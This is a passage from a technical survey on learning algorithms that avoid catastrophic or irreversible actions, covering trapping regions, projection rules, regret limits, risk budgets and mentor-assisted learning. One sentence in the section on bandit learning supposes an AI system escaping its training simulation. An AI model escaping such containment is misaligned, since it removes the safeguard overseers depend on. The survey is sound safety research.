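A low starting probability works well if both agents have one, but a cautious agent paired with a reckless one ends up skipping about half the time.

Runs that settle on the safe equilibrium usually include catastrophic choices before they settle. When both agents start from even odds, the chance that neither ever skips is the square of the single-agent survival probability at c = 0.1, or about 4 × 10⁻⁸. D'Andrea and colleagues leave open how long agents take to settle and whether the average time is finite.

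The outcome is more predictable if the agents respond to expected payoffs. Suppose skipping pays g more when the other agent skips and Δ less when it does not. An agent's log-odds of skipping then fall whenever the other's probability of skipping is below

Δ / (g + Δ)

If both agents start below this level, both probabilities fall in every round. The level is 50% in the simulated game, so two agents starting at 40% would always end up safe if they learned from expected payoffs. When they learned from sampled actions, 17.8% of the runs starting at 40% ended with both skipping, because a few unlucky draws early on can push the agents past 50%.

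### Trapping regions

The pairs of probabilities below Δ / (g + Δ) form a safe zone that the expected-payoff learners cannot leave. In *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023) propose finding such zones before deployment, including in systems that never converge. A trapping region is a bounded, closed set of joint strategies where one learning step from any point in the set lands strictly inside it, so learning that starts in the region stays there.

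The method checks box-shaped regions, where each strategy variable has a lower and an upper limit. If the learning steps are small enough, checking the faces of the box shows whether learning stays inside, because it would have to pass close to a face to escape. Learning must increase a variable on the face where that variable is at its lower limit, and decrease it on the opposite face. The paper gives an explicit maximum step size for which this test is valid.

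A face contains infinitely many points, so the algorithm also needs a limit on how quickly the learning direction can change from one point to another. It starts at the centre of the face:

1. If the direction there points outwards or along the face, the box fails.
2. If it points inwards by more than it could change between the centre and the edge, the whole face passes.
3. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the face in half and checks each part in the same way.

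When no formula for the learning dynamics is available, a second algorithm tests a grid of points on each face. Passing this test is strong evidence, but it is a proof only if the grid is fine enough given how quickly the direction can change.

Czechowski and Oliehoek tested both methods on agents that learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a strategy in small steps in the direction that improves its payoff. Their first example is a simplified model of two competing neural networks with one variable each. Learning moves away from the only equilibrium and ends up in a cycle. The algorithm still proved, within seconds, that the variables would stay between −0.1 and 0.1 for four strengths of interaction between the agents. It rejected these bounds for a fifth, stronger interaction.

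The second example is a simulated road network with four intersections, each of which learns to divide a 60-second cycle between two directions of traffic. The safety condition required that each direction always get at least 20 seconds of green. The grid test covered 125 points on each of the box's eight faces, took about half an hour on 32 processors, and found no violation. The learning runs plotted in the paper also stayed within the box.

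A trapping region that only keeps the catastrophic action's probability below ρ still allows up to ρT expected catastrophic choices over T rounds. Guaranteeing an expected total below 0.01 over a million rounds requires a ρ of at most 10⁻⁸. In the coordination game with expected payoffs, the probability also falls geometrically inside the safe zone, so the expected total stays bounded however long the game runs. If both agents start at a probability of one in a million and η is 0.1, each is expected to make about 10⁻⁵ catastrophic choices over an endless run.

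The number of test points needed for the check grows exponentially with the number of strategy variables. The traffic example has four variables and needed 1,000 points. With ten variables and the same spacing, the grid would need about 39 million.

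## Learning rules that bring the probability to exactly zero

An action whose probability is exactly zero adds nothing to the expected number of catastrophic choices, however long the run lasts. Multiplicative weights never brings a probability to zero, but a slightly modified rule does. The modified rule removes the risk late in a run. With equal starting weights, however, most of the risk comes early, when the modification reduces it only modestly.

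As before, figures without a named source are calculated from the update rule. Unless stated otherwise, they assume two actions with equal starting weights, full feedback and a constant gap. The symbol c stands for ηΔ.

### Why multiplicative weights stops short of zero

Each round, multiplicative weights chooses the probabilities that maximise accumulated payoff minus an entropy penalty:

Σ p_i × (total payoff of action i so far) − (1/η) × Σ p_i ln p_i

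As with the entropy bonus, moving a little probability from one action to another at the maximum gains nothing, so p_i is proportional to exp(η × total_i).

Suppose the catastrophic action has probability zero and its total payoff is G lower than the safe action's. Moving a small probability ε onto it lowers the expected total payoff by εG but reduces the entropy penalty by about ε ln(1/ε) / η. Since ln(1/ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks, the reduction in the penalty is larger than the loss in payoff for small enough ε, however large G is. Maximizing payoff minus penalty therefore always gives the catastrophic action a positive probability.

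If the entropy penalty is replaced with a squared one, (1/(2η)) × Σ p_i², the same move reduces the penalty by only about ε/η, so it is worthwhile only while G is below 1/η. Once G reaches 1/η, the best probability for the catastrophic action is exactly zero. This rule is called projection because its solution is the valid set of probabilities closest to the list of totals multiplied by η. Anderson and Leith (2019) prove in *Optimality of the Subgradient Algorithm in the Stochastic Setting* that, with any number of actions, an action has zero probability whenever another action's total leads it by at least 1/η.

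### Projection with two actions

Under projection, the safe action's probability minus the catastrophic one's equals η times the difference in their totals, up to a maximum of 1. With a constant gap,

p_t = (1 − ct) / 2 until t = 1/c, and 0 from then on

The probability falls in a straight line. Adding it up over the rounds gives

expected number = 1/(4c) + 1/4

which is exact when 1/c is a whole number. Comparing a sum with an area, as for multiplicative weights, gives a survival probability of about exp(−0.307/c) / √2, where 0.307 is 1 − ln 2.

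| c | Rounds until projection reaches zero | Expected number, multiplicative weights | Expected number, projection | Survival, multiplicative weights | Survival, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 7.2 | 2.75 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 70 | 25 | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

At c = 0.1, projection still leads to at least one catastrophic choice in 97% of runs. It leads to fewer catastrophic choices than multiplicative weights mainly because it lowers the probability of the catastrophic action faster at the same η. Near even odds, that probability drops by c/2 a round under projection and by c/4 under multiplicative weights.

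Most of this advantage disappears if the designer tunes each rule for regret. For projection with two actions, the standard argument bounds regret by 1/(4η) + ηT/4, which is smallest at η = 1/√T. The expected number of catastrophic choices is then about 0.25√T / Δ, compared with 0.29√T / Δ for multiplicative weights. With T = 10,000 and Δ = 0.1, projection makes about 250 catastrophic choices in expectation and multiplicative weights about 295.

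Projection can do worse than multiplicative weights when there are many actions. Its regret-optimal learning rate for K actions is about 2/√(KT), which falls much faster with K than the learning rate for multiplicative weights. With one safe action, 99 catastrophic ones and the same T and Δ, projection makes about 2,500 catastrophic choices and multiplicative weights makes about 760.

### Steep and non-steep penalties

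Mertikopoulos and Sandholm call a penalty steep if its slope becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero, as the entropy penalty's does. If the slope stays finite everywhere, the probability of a strictly dominated action reaches zero in finite time.

The Tsallis family of penalties contains both kinds:

Σ (p_i − p_i^q) / (q(1 − q)), for q > 0

As q approaches 1, this penalty becomes the entropy penalty, and at q = 2 it equals the squared penalty up to a constant. It is steep exactly when q is at most 1, so multiplicative weights, which corresponds to q = 1, is at the boundary between steep and non-steep penalties.

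Mertikopoulos and Sandholm derive, in continuous time, how fast the probability of a dominated action falls to zero under each penalty. The table also lists the risk for two actions at c = 0.1.

| Penalty | How the probability falls | After 1,000 rounds | Expected catastrophic choices, endless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, −Σ ln p_i | like 1/t | 1.0% | infinite |
| Tsallis, q = 1/2 | like 1/t² | 0.04% | 16.8 |
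| Entropy, q = 1 | exponentially | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 7.2 |
| Tsallis, q = 3/2 | to zero after 20 rounds | 0 | 4.2 |
| Squared, q = 2 | to zero after 10 rounds | 0 | 2.75 |

The logarithmic penalty is the limit of the family as q approaches zero. Under this penalty, the probability of a catastrophic choice shrinks like 1/t. The sum of 1/t diverges, so a learner with independent draws never stops making catastrophic choices, even with a constant gap and a fixed learning rate. It makes about 111 in a million rounds. Between q = 1/2 and q = 2, the late risk goes from shrinking slowly to being exactly zero, while the total risk changes only by a factor of six.

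*The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) gives matching rates for learning in separate rounds. It studies sets of actions that no agent can leave without losing payoff. The simplest such set is a strict equilibrium. If agents start with a strong enough preference for such a set, they converge to it with high probability. They do so exponentially fast under entropy regularization with a constant learning rate, and in finitely many rounds under projection.

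### A low start means something different

A low starting probability protects a projection learner well if the payoff gap is steady, because projection subtracts a fixed amount from the probability each round, whereas multiplicative weights removes a fixed fraction. With p0 = 10⁻⁶ and c = 0.02, projection brings the probability to zero after one round of feedback, so the total risk is 10⁻⁶, compared with about 5 × 10⁻⁵ under multiplicative weights.

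Noise reverses this. In the earlier example, the safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55 and the catastrophic action does so with probability 0.45. At η = 0.2 and p0 = 10⁻⁶, the catastrophic action is chosen 10⁻⁴ times on average under multiplicative weights and about six times under projection. Under projection, a single round in which only the catastrophic action gives a reward raises its probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10%.

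The designer can avoid this by setting a head start in payoffs instead of a probability. For multiplicative weights at η = 0.2, a starting probability of one in a million is equivalent to a payoff lead of 69 for the safe action. A projection learner with the same lead starts the catastrophic action at a probability of exactly zero and raises it only after the lead falls below five. With this head start, the expected number of catastrophic choices is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. How easily a zero is lost therefore depends on how far the totals are past the cutoff.

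### When a dropped action returns

If payoffs change, an action can come back from zero. How fast it does so depends on what the learner remembers. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) distinguishes two versions of projection:

- Lazy projection, the version used so far, keeps the running totals and projects them each round.
- Greedy projection keeps only the current probabilities. It adds η times the latest payoffs to them and projects the result.

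In the earlier example, the catastrophic action pays 0.1 less than the safe one for 1,000 rounds and then 0.4 more, with η = 0.1. The safe action's cumulative lead is 100 when the payoffs change. Under lazy projection, the catastrophic action's probability stays at zero for another 225 rounds, until the lead is down to 10, and then climbs to 50% over the next 25. Reaching 50% therefore takes 250 rounds, the same as under multiplicative weights. Under greedy projection, the probability is 2% after one round and 50% after 25, because this rule keeps no record of the action's earlier low payoffs.

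The same lack of memory makes greedy projection vulnerable to noise. With the noisy payoffs above and η = 0.1, the probability of the catastrophic action under greedy projection behaves like a random walk that cannot go below zero. It averages about 10% in the long run, so about one choice in ten continues to be catastrophic. A learner using lazy projection makes about 41 catastrophic choices in total, even if the run never ends.

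Anderson and Leith prove the general result for lazy projection when payoffs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. With a learning rate that falls like 1/√t, applied to the totals, the learner eventually puts all its probability on the best action, and its expected payoff shortfall is at most of order 1/Δ however long it runs. They also show by example that the greedy version has no such guarantee. For two actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, they suggest a rate of 1/√(2t). At a steady gap of 0.1, this rate brings the probability of the catastrophic action to zero after 200 rounds. The learner makes about 34 catastrophic choices in that time, compared with 60 for multiplicative weights with its own decreasing schedule.

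Greedy projection may never permanently eliminate an action, even one that is strictly dominated. *The Projection Dynamic and the Replicator Dynamic* (Sandholm, Dokumacı and Lahkar, 2008) gives an example in which a large population plays Rock-Paper-Scissors and follows a continuous-time counterpart of greedy projection. The payoff is 2 for a win and −3 for a loss. A fourth strategy, Twin, is a copy of Scissors whose payoff is always 0.1 lower.

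While all four strategies are in use, Twin's share falls steadily relative to Scissors' and reaches zero. Scissors then also does badly, and because its share keeps falling while Twin's cannot, Twin recovers what it had lost relative to Scissors. When conditions favour Scissors again, both shares grow, and the population settles into a cycle in which Twin's share varies between zero and about 36%.

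Mertikopoulos and Sandholm point out that this cannot happen when learners project their accumulated payoffs (lazy projection), because Twin's accumulated payoff keeps falling further behind that of Scissors even while nobody plays Twin. If all actions start with equal accumulated payoffs, the probability of a strictly dominated action reaches zero within 1/(ηΔ) rounds and stays there.

### Zero under bandit feedback

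A bandit learner gets no feedback about an action with zero probability. The usual estimate divides the payoff by the action's probability to correct for how rarely the learner tries it, which is impossible when that probability is zero. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm note this difficulty for non-steep penalties.

Boone and Mertikopoulos keep every action's probability above zero by mixing the learner's probabilities with uniform exploration. Before mixing, projection still brings the catastrophic action's probability to zero in finite time, but the learner draws its actions from the mixture, so the risk remains. Their theorem lets the exploration rate in round t shrink like t^(−b), with b below 1/2. With ten actions, one of them catastrophic, and a rate of t^(−0.4), exploration alone leads to about 660 catastrophic choices in a million rounds.

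### Zeros from rounding

On a computer, multiplicative weights can also bring the probability to exactly zero by accident, through rounding. The smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. At c = 0.1, the catastrophic action's weight relative to the safe one falls below this after roughly 7,450 rounds and becomes zero. If the program stores weights, the probability then stays at zero permanently. If it stores payoff totals or log-weights, the probability can become positive again.

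Random-number generators have a coarser limit, because many produce only multiples of 2⁻⁵³, or about 10⁻¹⁶. Suppose the program chooses the catastrophic action when the random number is below p = 10⁻⁴⁰. A draw of exactly zero still selects the action, so the action's real probability is about 10⁻¹⁶. If the program instead chooses the action when the number is at least 1 − p, that threshold rounds to 1 and no draw can select it. At c = 0.1, the probability falls to 2⁻⁵³ only after about 367 rounds, when almost all the risk has passed.

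### Masks and thresholds

A mask gives the catastrophic action a starting weight of zero, which removes both the early and the late risk. Multiplicative weights keeps that weight at zero, but some other rules do not. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) lists projection among the "innovative" dynamics, in which strategies absent at the start can appear later. A designer who uses projection must therefore delete the action from the list of options. The same applies to a designer who adds an exploration floor or fixed-share mixing after the update.

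A mask reduces total payoff if the excluded action was safe and better. If that action's payoff would have been 0.1 higher in each of a million rounds, the mask loses 100,000 in total. A starting probability of one in a million loses only about 138 at η = 0.1, because the learner shifts to the better action after about 1,400 rounds. If the action is catastrophic and its payoff is 0.1 lower, the low starting probability leaves a risk of about one in 10,000 that the learner ever takes it.

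If there is a 1% chance that the action is safe and better, the mask has an expected loss of 1,000, while the low start has an expected loss of about 1.4 plus one ten-thousandth of the damage from a catastrophe. The mask is the better choice only if that damage exceeds about ten million, in units where the highest payoff in a round is 1. A designer may well accept the loss from the mask for an action that must never happen, but using the mask requires knowing which action to exclude.

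The learner can instead permanently drop any action whose probability falls below a threshold, but this prevents few catastrophic choices. At c = 0.1 with equal initial weights, a 1% threshold takes effect after 46 rounds and prevents only about 0.1 of the 7.2 expected.

It can also remove the safe action by mistake, after which the learner takes the catastrophic action in every later round. With normally distributed noise, a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the Brownian approximation used earlier gives a chance of this of about one in 100 million for η = 0.1 and about 14% for η = 1. A safer version sets small probabilities to zero when drawing an action but keeps updating the underlying weights, so a wrongly dropped action can recover.

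### Truncated noisy best response

Singh and Brown (2026), in *Truncated Noisy Best-Response Algorithms*, apply a threshold to payoffs instead of probabilities. At each step, one of two agents, picked at random, computes the payoff of each of its actions against the other agent's current action. It then picks at random among the actions whose payoff is within β of the best. All other actions have zero probability at that step, even if it is the first.

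The paper considers problems where the agents share an objective with diminishing returns, such as covering as many valuable sites as possible. Each agent's payoff is the value it adds to what the other already covers. These payoffs guarantee that every equilibrium is worth at least half the optimum. The worst equilibria are easy to leave because an agent loses little by moving away from them, and a small β lets the agents escape them without allowing very bad actions.

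With the optimum scaled to 1, the guarantee concerns recurrent outcomes, meaning those that the agents keep returning to once they have settled into a long-run pattern:

- If the pattern includes the optimum, every outcome in it is worth at least 1/2 − 3β/2.
- If it does not, every outcome in it is worth more than 1/2 − β/2, and at least one is worth more than 1/2 + β.

At β = 0.1, the agents eventually stop producing any outcome worth less than 0.35. The set of recurrent outcomes depends only on β, not on how the agents divide probability among the permitted actions. Under log-linear learning, by contrast, agents choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its current payoff, so every outcome is recurrent, including the worst.

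Choosing β involves a trade-off. In one of the paper's examples, if β is very small, the agents can get stuck at an equilibrium worth 0.51. At β = 0.1 they always leave it and settle on the optimum, but at larger β every outcome becomes recurrent. In simulations with 50 actions per agent, the worst recurrent outcome was well above the guaranteed level.

The guarantee covers only the long-run pattern, so agents can still start at a catastrophic outcome or pass through one before settling. It also covers only two agents, and Singh and Brown have found no straightforward way to extend it to more. Each agent must be able to evaluate every action before choosing, which is hard when there are many actions and impossible if the agent can learn an action's payoff only by trying it. If the payoffs leave out the harm, a catastrophic action can have the best payoff or one within β of it, and the rule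 will then permit that action.

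## Why low regret does not protect against irreversible actions

A learner can have very low regret and still be almost certain to take an irreversible action at some point. Regret is a total over the whole run, so if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, one catastrophic choice adds at most 1 to it. The standard guarantees allow many such choices.

In *Learning with catastrophes*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano notes that reliably avoiding catastrophes usually requires strong statistical assumptions. The methods in this section all rely on information that the learner cannot safely get by trial and error, such as a list of dangerous actions, estimates of their risk, or a mentor's advice. Figures without a named source are again short calculations.

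### What a regret bound allows

Suppose the safe action is the best one in every round and the catastrophic action pays at least Δ less. Each catastrophic choice then adds at least Δ to regret, and no other choice brings regret back down. If a theorem limits expected regret to R, it follows that

expected number of catastrophic choices ≤ R / Δ

To show that this number is below 0.01, R would have to be below 0.01Δ. No worst-case guarantee can be that small. Suppose a fair coin decides each round which of two actions pays 1, and the other pays 0. The learner cannot predict the coin, so it earns T/2 on average whatever it does. The action that ends up ahead earns T/2 plus half the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, and that difference averages about √(2T/π). The average regret is therefore

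√(T / (2π)) ≈ 0.40√T

Some sequence of tosses must give a regret at least as large as the average, so a bound that holds for all payoffs cannot be lower than that average.

Since Δ is at most 1, R/Δ is also at least about 0.40√T. The exact value of this lower limit is above 1 whenever T is 7 or more, so no worst-case regret bound can then show that the expected number of catastrophic choices is below one. With T = 10,000 and Δ = 0.1, the lowest possible bound would allow 399 expected catastrophic choices, and the standard bound for multiplicative weights allows 589.

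Assigning the catastrophic action a loss of M instead of 1 does not help. The gap can then be as large as M, but when a coin flip decides between payoffs of 0 and M, the smallest possible R also grows by a factor of M, so the ratio of R to the gap stays the same.

Bounds that assume random payoffs with a fixed gap Δ do not grow with T, but they are still too large to rule out a catastrophic choice. Mourtada and Gaïffas's bound of (4 ln K + 25) / Δ allows 29 catastrophic choices with three actions, even at the largest possible gap of 1.

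A bound on the shortfall against one particular action can be much smaller. If the safe action starts with probability 1 − p0, the mix-loss argument limits the learner's shortfall against it to

−ln(1 − p0) / η + ηT / 8

At the best η this is about √(p0 × T / 2). With p0 = 10⁻¹⁰, T = 10,000 and Δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.007 catastrophic choices. However, the protection comes from the starting weights, and the designer can set them this way only by knowing in advance which action is safe. With the same starting weights and no learning, the expected number of catastrophic choices would be 10⁻⁶.

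### Low regret with almost no chance of survival

Suppose a learner takes the catastrophic action with probability 1/(t + 1) in round t and draws independently each time. Its survival probability over T rounds is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1)

The expected number of catastrophic choices is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T + 1), which is about ln T − 0.42. Over a million rounds, this learner makes 13.4 catastrophic choices on average and has a one-in-a-million chance of making none. If the gap is 0.1, its total regret is 1.3, while the standard bound for two actions is 589. As the run gets longer, its regret per round and its chance of never making a catastrophic choice both tend to zero.

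A learner can also have high regret without ever causing a catastrophe. If it always takes a safe action whose reward is 0.1 lower than that of the best safe action, its regret after a million rounds is 100,000.

### When an action changes the rounds after it

Regret compares the learner's payoff with that of a fixed action on the same rounds. This makes sense if the learner's choices don't affect later payoffs. If an action ends the run, the comparison leaves out the payoffs lost in later rounds, which are most of the damage.

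Suppose the safe action has a payoff of 0.8, the catastrophic one has a payoff of 0.4, and every payoff after a catastrophic choice is 0. In a run of 1,000 rounds, a learner plays safe for nine rounds and takes the catastrophic action in round 10. Its total payoff is 9 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 7.6. With the payoffs that actually occurred, always choosing the safe action would have given 8.0, because both actions have a payoff of 0 after round 10. The measured regret is therefore 0.4. If the learner had always played safe, its total would have been 800, so its true loss is 792.4.

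*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner has no information about which is which. The paper points out that some performance measures compare the learner with a reference policy only from the states the learner has reached. By such a measure, a learner that has entered Hell does as well as possible from then on, because every action there is equally bad.

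Another way to measure regret is to compare the learner's history with the one the reference policy would have produced. This counts the full damage of an irreversible action, but an unaided learner then cannot guarantee low regret. Suppose the first action leads permanently to either Heaven, which gives a reward of 1 per round, or Hell, which gives 0. For any first-round probabilities the learner chooses, some version of the problem sends it to Hell with probability at least 1/2, so it loses about T/2 in reward on average over T rounds. More rounds do not help, because the feedback arrives after the only choice that matters.

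Plaut and colleagues group approaches to this problem by their assumptions. Most earlier work assumes that the learner can recover from any error, for example because someone periodically resets it. Other work gives the learner prior knowledge, such as the exact safety constraint or a fully safe policy. A smaller group of papers lets the learner ask for outside help.

### Risk budgets

A designer with prior knowledge can limit the risk directly, by choosing a total δ and dividing it among the rounds. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, one way to do this is to cap the probability of the catastrophic action in round t at

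6δ / (π²t²)

The expected number of catastrophic choices is then at most δ, even in an endless run. By the union bound, the probability of making at least one is also at most δ, whatever the payoffs are and whether or not the draws are independent. If the draws are independent and the probability of a catastrophic choice is always at the cap, Euler's product formula for the sine gives the probability of never making one as exactly sin(√(6δ)) / √(6δ). For δ = 1%, this is 99.003%.

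The learner updates its weights as usual. If the catastrophic action's probability is above the cap, the learner lowers it to the cap and gives the difference to the safe actions. If several actions are dangerous, the cap applies to their combined probability.

With δ = 1%, the cap on the probability of the catastrophic action is 0.6% in the first round, 0.006% in the tenth and about 6 × 10⁻⁹ in the thousandth. The caps for the first ten rounds add up to 94% of δ. For two equally weighted actions with ηΔ = 0.1, the cap lowers the learner's probability of choosing the catastrophic action for about 150 rounds, after which that probability is already below the cap. The cap reduces the expected number of catastrophic choices from 7.2 to at most 0.01.

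A designer who knows the horizon T can instead cap the probability of a catastrophic action at δ/T in every round. With δ = 1% and a million rounds, this cap is 10⁻⁸, which is stricter than the other cap for the first 780 rounds and looser afterwards.

Both versions require the designer to know which actions are dangerous, and at least one action must be safe so that it can receive the removed probability. Neither requires knowing the payoff gap. However, the learner can never adopt a capped action, even if it turns out to be safe and better, so it loses nearly as much payoff as it would with a mask. A budget also rules out an exploration floor whose total over the run exceeds δ, so a bandit learner will probably never try the action.

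Budgets are more flexible if the designer has an upper limit h_i on the chance that each action i causes a catastrophe in a given round. The learner can then choose any probabilities that satisfy

Σ p_i × h_i ≤ the budget for that round

With a budget of 10⁻⁸ a round, the learner can take an action with h = 10⁻⁶ up to 1% of the time if its other actions carry no risk, and an action with h = 10⁻⁸ in every round. The guarantee depends on the limits being correct. If the true risks are 100 times the limits, the total risk can be 100 times δ.

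### Bandit learning with catastrophes

*Online Learning 2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, presents an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor for learning which actions are dangerous from trials that do no harm. The learner first explores and sees the consequences of catastrophic choices, which is acceptable because the trials take place in a simulation or because human overseers evaluate the choices without carrying them out. It then picks one policy to deploy. Each policy has the payoff

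reward − risk / τ

where risk is its chance of causing a catastrophe and τ, the risk tolerance, is the chance of catastrophe that the designer would accept for one extra unit of reward.

If τ is tiny, payoffs can be as low as −1/τ, and a standard bandit algorithm needs a very large number of trials. The underlying difficulty is that dangerous situations may be rare. If a policy causes a catastrophe in one situation out of a million, and situations are drawn at their natural frequency, the learner needs about 4.6 million trials to have a 99% chance of seeing a catastrophe.

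The proposal draws situations from a guess about where catastrophes happen. The guess must contain a "grain of truth", meaning it gives dangerous situations at least a known fraction of the weight they have among actual catastrophes. If that fraction is 1/100, at least one draw in 100 is dangerous for the policy in the example, and about 460 trials are enough. The proposal also caps the penalty for risk. The number of trials then depends on how good the guess is and no longer on 1/τ.

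A later version of the model removes the separate exploration phase and lets an adversary choose the rewards and risks. The learner uses EXP3 and has access to estimates of each action's risk. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner picks an action with EXP3.
2. It flips a biased coin to decide whether the round is for exploration or deployment. The chance of exploration is at least risk/(zτ), or 1 if that ratio is above 1, where z is a number the designer chooses.
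3. In an exploration round, the learner sees the action's reward and risk, and the action has no real consequences. In a deployment round, the action has real consequences, but the learner sees nothing.

EXP3 uses the payoff reward − min(risk/τ, z), which caps the penalty at z. The cap only affects actions with a risk above zτ. The learner always explores these actions instead of deploying them, so the cap never lowers the penalty of a deployed action.

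With z = T^(1/6) and a minimum exploration probability of T^(−1/6), the regret and the number of exploration rounds are both of order T^(5/6) with high probability. Neither bound depends on τ. Ignoring constants, exploration takes up about 10% of the rounds when T = 10⁶ and 1% when T = 10¹².

The safety guarantee comes from the risk estimates. Every deployed action has a risk of at most zτ, whichever action EXP3 picks and whether or not it has learned anything. With T = 10⁶, z = 10 and τ = 10⁻¹⁰, the total risk over the run is at most 10⁻³. This guarantee fails if an estimate is too low. EXP3 moves the learner towards good actions that rarely need checking, so that it can deploy most of the time.

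The regret bound gives a second limit on the risk. The model assumes that one action never carries any risk. That action's total payoff cannot be negative, so the best action's cannot be either, and the learner's total is at least −regret. Since its rewards add up to at most T,

total risk in deployment ≤ τ × (T + regret)

To keep this below δ, the designer has to set τ to roughly δ/T, which is the equal-shares risk budget again.

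The estimates must also not be too high, because a learner that sends every action to exploration is safe but never deploys anything. The theorem therefore requires that the sum of the exploration probabilities based on the estimates be at most a constant times the sum of the ideal ones. Getting such estimates might take a lot of data labelled by people or simulations. The existence of an always-safe action is another strong assumption, because stopping is safe for a machine on a workbench but not for a car on a motorway.

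*Online Learning 2* acknowledges that its requirements seem "very tricky to meet". A guess about where catastrophes happen must contain a grain of truth for every policy. The learner must also know how often each situation will occur in deployment. If an AI system could escape its training simulation, failures during exploration would no longer be harmless.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace risk estimates with a mentor. In each round the agent sees an input x_t, such as a description of a patient or a traffic situation. It then either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these payoffs is the agent's overall survival probability,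 without any assumption that the rounds are independent. Regret is

mentor's product of payoffs − agent's product of payoffs

The aim is for both this total and the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor a question to tend to zero as the horizon grows.

Catastrophe can be almost certain even when the average risk per round is small, so we need the product of the per-round survival probabilities. If the chance of catastrophe is 1/√T in each of T rounds, the average risk tends to zero as T grows. But at T = 1,000,000, the probability of surviving every round is 0.999^1,000,000, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁵.

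The agent never observes payoffs, because in reality it can see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, which it applies to similar inputs using an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, if the mentor took some action for input x′, taking that action for a similar input x is at most L × (distance between x and x′) worse than taking the mentor's action for x. L measures how quickly the danger can change between inputs.

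### Why a mentor alone is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that a mentor and local generalization are not enough, in general, to avoid catastrophe. If an algorithm asks the mentor for help in a share of rounds that tends to zero, its worst-case expected regret tends to 1. In the proof, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor never does.

The proof uses inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and divides that range into f sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to L/(2f) at its centre. An answer in one section gives no information about any other, so the agent has to guess in every section it has not asked about.

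With L = 1, a million rounds and 10,000 sections, an agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unknown and guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore makes around 450,000 wrong choices, with an average risk of 1/40,000 each. These risks add up to about 11, so the agent's chance of surviving is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. If there were as many sections as rounds, each mistake would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with probability at least about exp(−L/2), or 61% for L = 1.

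### The algorithm and its bounds

To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. One of two conditions must hold:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers it can produce when an adversary picks the inputs.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, a less demanding measure, and the inputs are "smooth". This means that the adversary can choose only a distribution for each input, and that distribution cannot be too concentrated.

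The same conditions make ordinary online learning possible. Policies of the form "brake if the distance is below some cutoff" have an infinite Littlestone dimension but a finite VC dimension, so they meet these conditions only if the inputs are smooth.

The agent runs multiplicative weights over policies instead of actions, after replacing an infinite class with a finite set of policies that approximates it. Let n be the number of dimensions of an input and ε a small number:

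1. With probability 1/√(εT), the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer, and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with it by more than the best policy in the set does.
2. Otherwise it picks a policy at random in proportion to weight and looks at the action that policy proposes.
3. It searches its stored answers for a similar input for which the mentor took that action. If none lies within a distance of ε^(1/n), the agent asks the mentor. If one does, it takes the proposed action.

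Bad policies never lose all their weight, so the agent goes on making mistakes. Step 3 limits the harm. By local generalization, each mistake adds at most L × ε^(1/n) to the risk of that round. Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)). Leaving out logarithms and factors for the difficulty of the class,

- the number of mistakes grows like T^(1/(2n+1));
- the risk of each mistake shrinks like L × T^(−2/(2n+1));
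- their product, the total added risk, shrinks like L × T^(−1/(2n+1)).

The agent therefore makes more mistakes over longer horizons, but the danger of each mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes grows. The expected number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The proof first covers two actions, then extends to more by having the agent learn separately, for each action, whether the mentor would take it.

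The exponents become much worse as the number of dimensions grows. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions n | Added risk at a million rounds | Share of those rounds with a question | Rounds until the added risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 10⁴² |

The full bound also contains a factor of log T. At a million rounds this factor is about 14, so the bound can exceed 1 even for n = 1. Computation is another obstacle, because the agent needs a weight for every policy in the finite set, which can have up to (41/ε)^d members for a class of VC dimension d. With n = 1, a million rounds and d = 10, that is about 10⁵⁶ policies. Plaut and colleagues list the running time as an open question.

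The same shrinking bound holds for ordinary regret, which adds up payoffs instead of multiplying them. In this setting, ordinary regret is the agent's risk summed over all rounds, minus the mentor's. The bound does not contradict the 0.40√T limit, because the coin-toss argument behind that limit assumes that the better action is unpredictable in every round and that a wrong choice loses a full unit. In this setting, the mentor follows a fixed policy from a learnable class, and the distance test keeps the loss from each mistake small.

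### Does the mentor do the real work?

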